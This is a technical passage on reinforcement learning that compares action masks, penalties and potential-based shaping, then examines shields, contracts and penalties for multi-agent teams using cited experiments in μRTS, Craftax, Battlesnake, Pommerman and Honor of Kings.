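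Passivity can also be hard to reverse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses models that lose reward for wrong answers but may decline to answer. If the model answers with probability $\pi$, the reward gradient contains the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The term usually added to pull the model back towards its original behaviour has the same factor in its gradient, so both gradients shrink towards zero as the model stops answering.

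Many systems clip rewards to a narrow range, which makes a small loss count nearly as much as a large gain. This is a problem in the video game Pitfall, where small losses are common and large gains are rare. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on an exploration method for hard video games, clipping made learning in Pitfall almost impossible, and multiplying all rewards by 0.001 instead solved the problem by preserving their relative sizes. A developer who adds penalties to a system that clips rewards could run into the same problem.

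### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add rewards that is guaranteed not to change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, attach a score $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and pay the agent for changes in it:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem says that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The reason is that the payments cancel. Over a long episode the discounted sum is

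$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All the potential terms cancel except that of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Each action's value in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Without discounting, this requires the final state to have a potential of zero. The guarantee applies to a single agent and takes a different form when several agents learn together.

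Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper illustrate the alternative with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at its goal. If the developer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 points and a step back gives −1. The bicycle can then ride back and forth, gaining 1 point each time, and never arrive. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back gives −4 and the round trip gives −2, as it did originally. The problem of endless riding occurred in a 1998 experiment, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the start.

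A flat penalty for breaking a rule usually can't be written as a difference in potential. If a warehouse robot can leave a spot and return to it in $k$ allowed moves, none of those moves carries a penalty, so each must satisfy $\gamma\Phi(s') = \Phi(s)$. Combining these equations around the loop gives $\Phi(s) = \gamma^k\Phi(s)$, which for $\gamma$ below 1 is true only if $\Phi(s) = 0$. Every state on the loop therefore has a potential of zero, and a forbidden shortcut between two of them would have to add 0 to the reward instead of $-\lambda$. A robot that takes the shortcut on every lap is penalized each time, and nothing later in the lap offsets the penalty.

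Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any extra reward without the potential form may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. A wall penalty in Battlesnake is safe because the developer knows that hitting a wall never helps, but the developer doesn't know that about breaking a heuristic rule.

Some rules are easy to convert into a potential, especially those that promote an outcome. For "go for food when health is low", the potential can be −0.1 times the distance to the food while the snake is hungry, and zero otherwise. If the snake becomes hungry six cells from food, it loses 0.6 at once and regains 0.1 with each step closer. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to zero over the whole trip, so the snake can't gain from them by going hungry on purpose or circling the food.

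*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a value-based learner with a potential-based shaping reward makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Experience can correct those initial estimates, whereas a flat penalty permanently changes the objective. The potential also lowers the value of every action in a state equally, so it leaves all advantages unchanged. In a policy-gradient method with an exact value function, it would therefore have no effect on the average update. Any benefit to policy-gradient methods comes from making the value function easier to learn.

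### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón first posted the best-known direct comparison of masks and penalties in June 2020. A single agent played μRTS, a simplified strategy game, on maps of four sizes. It got +1 each time its worker harvested a resource and another +1 for returning it to base. A game lasted up to 200 steps, and each agent trained for 500,000 steps. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action, a correct mask, and the naive mask that restricts sampling but not the gradient. They trained four agents for each setting, and the table gives their average return over the last ten games.

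| Method | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Naive mask | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |

The masked agents earned a return of 40 on every map. On the three larger maps, no penalty size produced a return above 1. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 also reached 40, but they took 14% of the training time to get there, compared with 9% for the masked agents.

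Most of the difference comes from how rarely a random action is valid. On the largest map, the agent selects a unit to command by picking one of 24 × 24 = 576 cells, and usually only two of them contain a unit it can use, its base and its worker. A random choice is valid with probability 2/576, which the paper gives as 0.0034. In a 200-step game, a random agent makes 0.7 valid choices on average, and in half of its games it makes none.

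Earning a reward is harder still. The agent has to pick the worker (1 in 576), the harvest action (1 in 6) and the right direction (1 in 4), so even with the worker already next to a resource, the chance is 1 in 13,824 per step. Masking the choice of unit raises this to 1 in 48. In the experiment, agents with penalties got their first reward on this map after 7,000–9,600 steps, and masked agents after about 350.

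During that time, the penalized agent learns from its invalid actions. At 0.01 per invalid action, the penalties in a random game total about 2, the same size as the reward for delivering one resource. At 1 per invalid action, they total about 200, so nearly all of the agent's early feedback is about which units it may command rather than about harvesting.

On the 10 × 10 map, agents trained with any penalty above zero learned not to choose empty cells, ending up at 0.00 such choices per game, but they earned a reward of 0.50 at most. They could obey the rule without earning much because the game has a "do nothing" action. An agent that always selects its own base and tells it to do nothing breaks no rule and earns no reward. "Harvest", by contrast, is invalid unless the worker is next to a resource and faces it, so an agent that experiments with harvesting mostly collects penalties. Without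 a penalty, agents on the largest map chose an empty cell in 198 of 200 steps, having never learned which units they could command.

With a penalty of 1 on the largest map, agents averaged 50 such choices per game. Since the average covers four runs, it could mean that three agents learned the rule and one chose an empty cell almost every time.

The naive mask did surprisingly well given that its gradient is wrong. On the smallest map it beat the correct mask because its agents learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side. It was less reliable on larger maps, and on the largest it took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for the correct mask. Both masks found their first reward almost immediately, which suggests that restricting the agent's choices matters more here than having the right gradient.

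These results come from one easy task, one set of training parameters and a rule that excludes only impossible actions. A mask would probably help less in a game with few actions. In Battlesnake, a random move reverses the snake a quarter of the time, so the snake still learns something else from the other three quarters of its moves. The gap should grow with the share of actions the rule excludes, as it did between the smallest map and the rest.

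An agent trained with a penalty also learns too little from each mistake. If a rule forbids an action in some state, it always forbids it there, so one attempt should be enough to learn this. Reboul and colleagues argue that penalties lose this advantage because they mix information that is certain with a noisy reward, and the agent has to average over both. In their model, each attempt reveals an exact validity score that depends linearly on $d$ known features. A learner that avoids every violation it can deduce from earlier attempts makes at most $d$ mistakes in total. A penalized policy network has no such limit, because each mistake only slightly lowers the probability of the forbidden action.

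### Valid-action suppression

Learning a rule from experience can also make a policy less likely to choose an action in states where it is allowed. Zabounidis and colleagues call this valid-action suppression. In their example, a corridor has a staircase at the end, and the action "descend" works only on the staircase but is the only way to reach the goal.

At first all actions are equally likely. The agent tries "descend" in the corridor, where it achieves nothing, and the update lowers that action's logit. The agent uses the same weights at the staircase, so the logit drops there too. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, where it needs to descend, it almost never tries that action.

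The theorem covers policies with logits of the form $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of features describing the state and $w_a$ is a list of weights for action $a$. In a neural network, the last hidden layer plays the part of $\phi$. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every state the agent visits, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one by some margin.
- The features of the unvisited state $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. Formally, $\phi(s^*)$ has a positive inner product with an average of the visited features, in which a state counts for more if the agent often tries the action there and loses a lot by it.

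Under the first condition, the average update to the action's logit in a visited state is $\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$, which is negative. Under the second, each update also lowers the logit at $s^*$, by

$$\kappa = \eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $K_T$ be the sum of these reductions over $T$ updates. The changes to all $n$ logits in a state add up to zero, so the denominator of the softmax can't fall below its starting level. It follows that

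$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

Suppose there are four actions, and training has lowered the logit for "descend" by 5 in the corridor. If the overlap carries 80% of this decrease to the staircase, $K_T$ is 4 and the probability of "descend" there is at most 0.0046, down from 0.25. The agent would need more than 200 visits to the staircase, on average, to try "descend" there once.

The bound is exponential in $K_T$, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay in the journal version as exponential in the number of gradient steps. Each reduction is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the reductions shrink as the action becomes rare in the corridor. The decay is exponential in the number of gradient steps only while $\kappa$ stays above some fixed level.

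Suppression doesn't require an explicit penalty, since wasting a turn can be enough to make an action worse than the alternatives. In Craftax, one of the test games, an invalid action does nothing and carries no penalty. But some reward must be within reach. If every action in the corridor earned zero forever, wasting a turn would be no worse than walking, and the first condition would fail. A penalty makes the invalid action worse even then, and a larger penalty increases $|A|$ and speeds up suppression.

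The measurements fit the theory. In Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of choosing "descend" on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. In a corridor game with 11 actions, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities were between about 0.5 and 1.

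Zabounidis and colleagues tested the second condition by comparing activations in the last hidden layer between states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't. The correlation was about 0.8 to 1.0 in masked networks, but suppression doesn't occur in those. In unmasked networks, where it does occur, the correlation was only about 0.3 for "descend". This is still positive, so some suppression should carry over. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, whereas a real network changes them during training.

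An entropy bonus might seem to be the obvious remedy, since it rewards the agent for keeping every action possible. In theory it prevents the probability from falling below

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a typical $\beta$ of 0.01, this is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is zero for all practical purposes. The journal version calls entropy regularization "reactive rather than preventive". It has no direct effect on states the agent hasn't visited, and it only counteracts suppression once the agent gets there and the probability is already low.

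Training without a mask mostly delays learning. After a billion frames of Craftax, the unmasked agents had final returns of 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9 with three types of network, compared with 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6 for the masked agents. In a simpler version of the game, the differences were within 0.6 points, and the unmasked agent did better in one case. However, an unmasked agent with a small training budget might never catch up.

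All of these experiments involve a single agent. In a multi-agent game, actions that are rarely valid but sometimes decisive are most at risk. Battlesnake's four moves don't fit that description, because each is fatal for one heading and usually safe for the others, so every move succeeds at times early in training.

### Is an infinite penalty the same as a mask?

*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chess-playing language models, argues that if a larger penalty makes violations less attractive, an infinite one should rule them out. In its formal model, a move outside the allowed set ends the episode and incurs a fixed penalty. As the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy gives such moves zero probability, as a hard mask would.

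This is true of the optimum, where by the break-even rule a large enough finite penalty has the same effect, but it's false for training. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so under an infinite penalty every policy the network can represent has a return of minus infinity, and the returns can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. A mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the first game, so the agent never incurs a penalty.

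Very large finite penalties cause a milder form of this problem. Zhang and colleagues train their models by sampling eight answers to the same prompt and scoring each by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. If one of the eight breaks the rule and the penalty is enormous, that answer scores about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38, so good and bad legal moves get almost the same score. Many PPO implementations, including Huang and Ontañón's, also rescale advantages by their standard deviation, so they have the same weakness.

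The "verbalized" mask in this study is a list of allowed moves in the prompt. The system doesn't edit the model's output probabilities, so the model can still choose a move that isn't on the list and get the penalty. The main innovation is to shorten the list during training so that the model doesn't keep proposing the same few moves. The model proposes eight moves for a position. If they don't include the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish, the system deletes the legal moves the model has already tried from the list and asks again, for up to four rounds.

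Zhang and colleagues trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles and in full games against a weak version of Stockfish. Shortening the list improved both models' puzzle accuracy and the quality of their moves in full games, and the smaller model trained this way beat the larger one trained without it. But the comparison models also had the list of legal moves and the penalty, so the study measures the benefit of forcing a model to try new moves and doesn't compare a mask with a penalty.

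### When a penalty is the better tool

A penalty doesn't require a list of allowed actions, and the agent's actions don't have to be checked against the rule after training. A masked agent still needs its mask then, unless it has also learned to predict which actions are valid. A penalized agent has practised avoiding forbidden actions by itself, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid them.

The agent can also break a rule enforced by a penalty when the rule is wrong. In the example of the snake on the left wall, two safety rules together forbade all four moves. If the rule about the longer rival is a penalty of 0.3 instead of a mask, the snake loses 0.3 for entering one of the two cells within the rival's reach, plus 1 if the rival goes there too. It loses at least 1 for certain death. The snake should therefore take the risk whenever the chance of a collision is below 70%, and it can learn this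 without special fallback code.

By the break-even rule, a penalty of 0.3 means that breaking the rule is justified if it gains the agent more than 0.3 in reward. This often matches an expert's view of a heuristic rule better than a ban does. When the rule excludes impossible actions, however, the flexibility has no value and slows training.

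## What changes when rules bind several agents at once?

When several agents act at once, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. For example, two robots, A and B, meet at a doorway wide enough for one. Each can go or wait, and only one of the four joint actions, both going, causes a crash. A developer wants to rule out the crash and leave everything else to learning.

### Separate masks and joint rules

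Suppose robots A and B each have their own mask and choose without knowing the other's choice. Any action A's mask allows can then occur together with any action B's mask allows, so if both masks allow "go", the robots can crash. To prevent this, the masks must remove "go" from one robot, which gives the other priority, or from both, which makes both always wait. No pair of masks can prevent crashes and still allow all three safe joint actions: only A goes, only B goes, or both wait.

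*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) opens with a case of the same form. If each agent's mask allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent can choose "go" and both must wait, even when the team would get the most reward by letting A through.

Separate masks rule out more safe joint actions as the number of robots grows. Five robots at the doorway have six safe joint actions, since either all of them wait or exactly one goes. Separate masks can allow "go" for at most one robot, so they keep at most two of the six. With $n$ robots, they keep at most two of $n+1$.

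In practice, splitting a central shield into separate shields for each agent may rule out few additional joint actions on average. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a collision shield for two agents on a grid with five actions each, or 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 joint actions on average, and the separate shields derived from it allowed 22.07. But the additional restrictions fall on states where the agents are close together, which is where a collision rule matters.

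Giving each agent a separate mask doesn't have to exclude the best behaviour. Adalat and colleagues point out that when a team shares one reward and sees the whole state, some optimal joint policy is deterministic, so it needs only one joint action in each state. A pair of masks can always allow that joint action. But the developer has to decide which agent goes first before training has shown which order is better.

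### When every robot gives way

A developer may give every robot the same rule, such as "if another robot is at the doorway, wait". If two robots reach the doorway together, each sees the other and waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so they wait again and never get through.

If two robots are in mirror-image situations, a rule that is a fixed function of the situation gives both the same mask, however it is worded. The robots can crash if the mask allows "go" and will deadlock if it forbids "go". Training can't break the deadlock, because the mask has removed the only action that would.

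Something therefore has to differ between the robots, such as an identity number. A coin toss has to be shared and pick a single winner, because with separate tosses both robots would get permission to go a quarter of the time.

Identical rules can also make agents choose the same target. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation*, describe delivery drones that all follow the same greedy formula. Several pick the same high-value task and bring far more capacity than it needs, while other tasks get too little.

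An overly cautious rule can lead agents to finish fewer tasks than they would with no rule at all. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) placed two agents that moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, the agents collided in 73% of runs and both reached their targets in 27%. A conservative shield prevented every collision, but it often forced the agents to stay in place, and they reached their targets in only 5% of runs. A more permissive shield also prevented every collision, and the agents reached their targets in 93% of runs.

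### Priority, sequence and central control

*Fixed priority* is the simplest way to break the tie. The method of Melcer and colleagues produces it automatically. It starts from one safe joint action, such as both robots waiting, and tries to add individual actions one at a time. Adding "go" for A creates one new joint action, (go, wait), which is safe, so the method allows it. Adding "go" for B would then create (wait, go) and (go, go), and the second is a crash, so the method rejects it. Melcer and colleagues call the result "right of way". B may wait indefinitely if A always has a reason to go.

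*Rotating priority* divides the waiting among the robots, but they need a common clock and may waste turns. If the right to pass rotates among five robots and only one is at the door, that robot waits an average of two steps for its turn. Rotating only among the robots at the door avoids this delay, provided every robot knows which ones are there.

Alternatively, the robots can *choose in sequence*. A picks first, and the code then computes B's mask from A's choice. If A waits, B may go. This allows all three safe joint actions, or all six with five robots. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, Tirel and Hashim, 2025) uses a sequential feasibility check of this kind to build the masks for agents that each run one workstation. The method requires communication at every step, and the delay grows with the number of agents. A's mask must also leave B at least one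 safe action. In a game like Battlesnake, where all moves are simultaneous, the method can coordinate only teammates, because opponents won't take part.

A *central joint mask* removes exactly the unsafe joint actions. One controller then has to choose for all the agents, from a list that grows exponentially with their number. Five robots with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions.

### Shields for teams

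*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested a central shield that corrects actions after the agents choose them. The shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. A program computes the shield in advance by solving a game in which the agents must stay safe whatever the environment does. The computation needs only a coarse model, such as one of how the agents' relative positions change.

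Two agents had to reach their targets on each of four grid maps. They learned with CQ-learning, a value-based method in which agents ignore each other except where conflicts occur. After 1,000 training episodes, their test results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Map | Reward, no shield | Collisions, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, split shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 89.53 | 0.40 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
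| Pentagon | 88.96 | 0.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 30.38 | 0.90 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 84.78 | 0.30 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions. The large gain in reward on the MIT map partly reflects a weak comparison, because independent Q-learning without a shield scored 77.33 there with no collisions. Melcer and colleagues later trained agents for 2.5 million steps on versions of the same maps and found no consistent gain in reward from shielding. On ISR, for example, returns were 90.4 with a central shield, 89.9 with separate shields and 90.0 with none, though the unshielded agents had 12.3 collisions per 100 test episodes. The shields thus reliably improved safety, but any benefit to reward may be limited to short training.

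Central shields scale badly with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on these maps, so they split each map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells and gave each block its own shield, a method they call factored shielding. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and it stays in place if the shield ahead blocks the move. The delays at borders help explain the lower rewards in the last column of the table.

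Splitting the shield made larger teams possible. In two navigation tasks with four agents, unshielded agents collided about 207 and 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never collided. In the task with more collisions, the unshielded agents earned more reward. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding* later proposed letting shields merge and split as agents move, so that the shields need not be so cautious at fixed borders.

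The separate shields of Melcer and colleagues need no communication once training starts. This works only if each agent can track the shield's internal state without seeing the others' actions. The loss in reward from using separate shields varied. With random starting positions on the Pentagon map, agents earned 80.3 with separate shields and 88.4 with a central one, a gap of more than two standard errors.

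The model behind a shield is also hard to write. Melcer and colleagues' collision shield for just two agents had 71,130 states before they removed duplicates and unreachable ones. They report that several versions of their models contained "subtle but serious bugs". In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same team turned to learning the shield instead of deriving it from a model and a written specification.

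Adalat and colleagues address the question of who should have priority by having each agent make a promise that the other agents' masks can rely on. If agent B promises to wait, agent A's mask can allow "go". Before training, a program certifies that the set of promises, called a contract, implies the team's safety rule and that every agent can keep its part. Contracts allow agents to rely on each other, whereas an earlier method, in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), let each agent rely only on those before it in a fixed order.

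A selection algorithm then chooses among the certified contracts. The team trains under the chosen contract for a block of episodes and records its reward. The algorithm favours the contracts that have recently earned the most reward but occasionally tries others. The team can therefore learn which agent should go first, and every contract it tries is safe.

In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. Separate shields must account for the possibility that a holder walks away, so they keep the runner out of the doorways. A contract that requires the holders to stay lets the runner through. In three of the six test environments, no set of separate shields without contracts could enforce the chosen safety rule. Where such shields existed, adding contracts raised the team's reward towards that of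 a centrally controlled team.

Searching for contracts takes a lot of computation. In the largest environments, the search examined up to 12,001 candidates and certified up to 390. The system can switch contracts only between episodes, so a contract such as "B always waits" would keep B waiting for the whole episode.

### When agents see different things

A mask computed from the full state can reveal things the agent can't see. For example, a mask might forbid a warehouse robot from driving forward into a blind corner whenever another robot is coming. The robot can infer from the missing action that another robot is there. Even if its network never reads the mask, the robot can learn to drive fast into every blind corner, because the mask always stopped it in time during training. If the robots later run without a central computer to compute the mask, this habit causes crashes.

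The mask can also confuse agents during training. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, note that a central shield allows or forbids an action for reasons the agent can't observe, so the environment may seem to change at random. They suggest this might explain why central shields don't help more. In their 2022 experiment with moving particles whose speed the agents couldn't see, separate shields beat a central one, 82.8 to 70.9 and 80.5 to 70.8. In the 2024 repeat, the two kinds of shield scored within each other's margin of error, so the evidence for this effect is weak.

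A mask that uses only the agent's own view avoids both problems, but it has to be safe in every state that fits that view. The developer therefore keeps only the actions allowed in all of those states, and there may be none.

What each agent can observe also affects which one should have priority. The agent that sees less should act predictably, and the other should adapt. In an example from the 2024 paper, two agents must pick the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. They succeed if agent 2 always picks the first action and agent 1 adapts. The reverse fails because agent 2 doesn't know which state it is in.

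With many states, there are too many such assignments to try one by one. Melcer and colleagues express the problem as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The general problem is undecidable, so their method sometimes fails to find a shield even when one exists.

They tested it in a game where two agents see only adjacent cells and must move on every turn, so waiting is not an option. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then has to recharge. On a 6 × 6 grid, the average returns were:

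| Recharge time | Own view only | Own view plus one step of memory | Central shield | No shield (collisions per 100 episodes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

All the shields prevented collisions, but shields based on an agent's own view reduced performance more when the agent could look less often. Memory helped because a recent view of an empty neighbourhood means the agent will stay safe for a moment. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents using the shield with memory had the highest average return, although returns for the unshielded and centrally shielded agents varied widely between runs.

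Yang and Yoshida's permissive shield also depends on what agents can see. With a view of one or two cells, two agents reached their targets in over 90% of runs. With no view, they did so in 30% of runs, and in 33% the shield at some point could not guarantee that any action was safe. With three agents on the same grid, the shield failed in this way in 41% of runs with a view of one cell and in 2% with a view of two.

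### Penalties in a team

A penalty avoids the product problem, since it leaves all four joint actions at the doorway available. But its effect on one robot now depends on what the other does. Suppose a robot earns 1 for getting through, and both robots lose $\lambda$ if they crash. Each cell gives A's reward and then B's:

| | B goes | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes | $-\lambda,\ -\lambda$ | 1, 0 |
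| A waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B goes with probability $q$, going earns A an average of $(1-q) - \lambda q$, and waiting earns 0. A should therefore go whenever

$$q < \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. This game has two equilibria in which the robots don't randomize: A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either robot would gain 1 by going.

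In another equilibrium, each robot goes with probability $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, they crash 25% of the time and one gets through 50% of the time. With $\lambda = 9$, they crash 1% of the time, one gets through 18% of the time, and both wait the remaining 81%. If the robots never settle on an order, a larger penalty mainly makes both of them wait more often.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the collision penalty for independent Q-learners. The agents took longer to reach their targets, and on two of the four maps they learned to give up on them. The higher penalty still didn't guarantee that collisions would stop.

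A penalty can also turn the "give way" rule into a deadlock. Suppose a robot loses 2 for going whenever another robot is at the door, even if they don't crash. Going past a waiting robot now earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the only equilibrium is for both robots to wait. With a penalty below 1, going past a waiting robot would still be better than waiting, and the two equilibria in which one robot goes and the other waits would remain.

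The developer must also decide which robots to penalize for a crash. Penalizing the whole team gives each robot a reason to prevent crashes between others, but makes the cause of a penalty harder to find. Suppose a robot can choose a careful move that never causes a crash or a careless one that causes a crash 10% of the time, and that the penalty is 1. If other robots crash on 30% of steps whatever it does, a shared penalty varies much more than one for its own crashes, so the robot needs almost six times as many trials to measure the difference between its two moves equally well.

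Another option is to penalize only the agent whose action the shield changed, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do. If both robots try to go, the shield needs to stop only one, so only that robot gets the penalty. If the code always stops B, A never gets a penalty for going and B learns to wait, so an arbitrary tie-break in the code ends up giving A priority.

Shared rewards cause the same confusion as shared penalties. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes it in Pommerman, a version of the video game Bomberman in which two teams of two try to blow each other up. If an agent kills one opponent and then itself, and its teammate kills the other opponent, both get the reward for winning, which may reinforce the suicide. An agent that hides while its teammate wins also gets rewarded. Gao and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for a teammate's death and a bonus of 0.5 for an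 enemy's, but they acknowledge that these still don't separate each agent's contribution, and the agents generally can't tell whose bomb exploded.

### Shaping and the choice of equilibrium

Potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged, but its guarantee for several agents is weaker. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proofs and showed that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. Each agent $i$ can have its own potential $\Phi_i$, and its extra rewards still add up to $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ whatever any agent does, so a change of policy that gained nothing before shaping also gains nothing after it.

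*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that any extra reward that is not potential-based changes the equilibria of some game. The shaping must also use the same discount factor as learning. *SAT-MARL* (2020) breaks this condition by using 1.0 for shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning, but its experiments suggest that the practical effect was negligible.

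The guarantee covers the set of equilibria but doesn't determine which one the agents reach. Suppose two robots can lift a heavy crate together for 4 points each, or each can carry a small box alone for 3. A robot that tries the crate alone gets 0. Both lifting the crate and both carrying boxes are equilibria, but trying the crate earns more on average than carrying a box only if the partner tries it more than 75% of the time. Two untrained robots that choose at random average 2 points for the crate and 3 for a box, so they learn to carry boxes. Noisy independent learners tend to settle on the safer equilibrium rather than the one that gives every agent more reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this tendency among the known failures of treating a game as several single-agent problems.

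Suppose we now add a potential that rises as a robot approaches the crate. Each step towards the crate earns a small immediate reward, and the total is subtracted at the end of the episode. The robots' early value estimates don't yet include this subtraction, so both head for the crate more often. If this raises the rate above 75%, the crate becomes the better choice, and the robots can keep lifting the crate after their estimates become accurate. A potential that rises near the boxes would make the worse outcome more likely.

 

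Shaping can thus improve or damage a team's final result without changing the equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the theory doesn't determine whether such a potential speeds up or slows learning.

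### Opponents that don't follow the rule

Developers often train agents for competitive games by self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. If all the copies obey a rule, none of them learns to face an opponent that breaks it. This matters for safety and heuristic rules, but not for legality rules, which no player can break.

Suppose every snake in Battlesnake has a mask that forbids moving into any cell that the head of an equally long or longer rival could reach this turn. When two snakes of equal length approach the same piece of food from opposite sides, neither may take it, so in self-play neither ever loses the food to the other. A rival without the mask can eat it at no risk because the masked snake never contests the cell. The rival is then longer and wins any later head-on collision. The masked snake has had no practice against such a rival, but its developer could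 provide some by removing the mask from some of its training opponents.

Learning agents can also exploit the rules of a hand-coded opponent. Pommerman has a rule-based baseline player, SimpleAgent, that finds its way, collects items and attacks. Gao and colleagues report that a learning agent can beat it without placing any bombs. The agent positions itself diagonally to block SimpleAgent's escape, so SimpleAgent gets stuck beside its own bomb and dies. This trick isn't difficult to learn, but the resulting policy doesn't work against other kinds of opponents.

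Changing one rule made the baseline much harder to beat. Gao and colleagues wrote CautiousAgent, a version of SimpleAgent that places a bomb only when it is certain to kill an opponent. Their trained team won about 70% of its games against SimpleAgents but only about 10% against CautiousAgents, counting draws as games not won.

To stop their agents from relying on such mistakes, Gao and colleagues trained them against opponents that never place bombs, so every win had to come from the agents' own attacks. The first opponents stood still, and later ones moved at random among the moves a safety filter allowed. But the agents met only their own and their teammates' bombs, so they got no practice against bombs placed by opponents.

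## How much have rules helped in multi-agent games and tasks?

A rule can help agents learn faster, score higher once trained, or commit fewer violations, but a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others. The best-known multi-agent experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and come from three games. Later studies cover factories, drones and computer networks, but few compare otherwise identical agents with and without the rule.

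### Honor of Kings

*Honor of Kings* is a mobile game in which each player controls one hero and tries to destroy the other side's base. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used self-play and a variant of PPO to train agents for the one-against-one version. The agents have an opponent but no teammates, so the study tests competition but not coordination.

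An action in this game has several parts: a button (move, attack or use a skill), a direction of movement, a direction for the skill and a target. The network chooses each part independently, which produces many combinations that make no sense. Ye and colleagues therefore added a mask based on the knowledge of experienced players. It excludes:

- moves into obstacles on the map
- attacks and skills that are still recharging
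- actions that an enemy's skill or equipment currently prevents
- actions that a particular hero or item doesn't permit

Although the mask draws on expert knowledge, these are nearly all legality rules.

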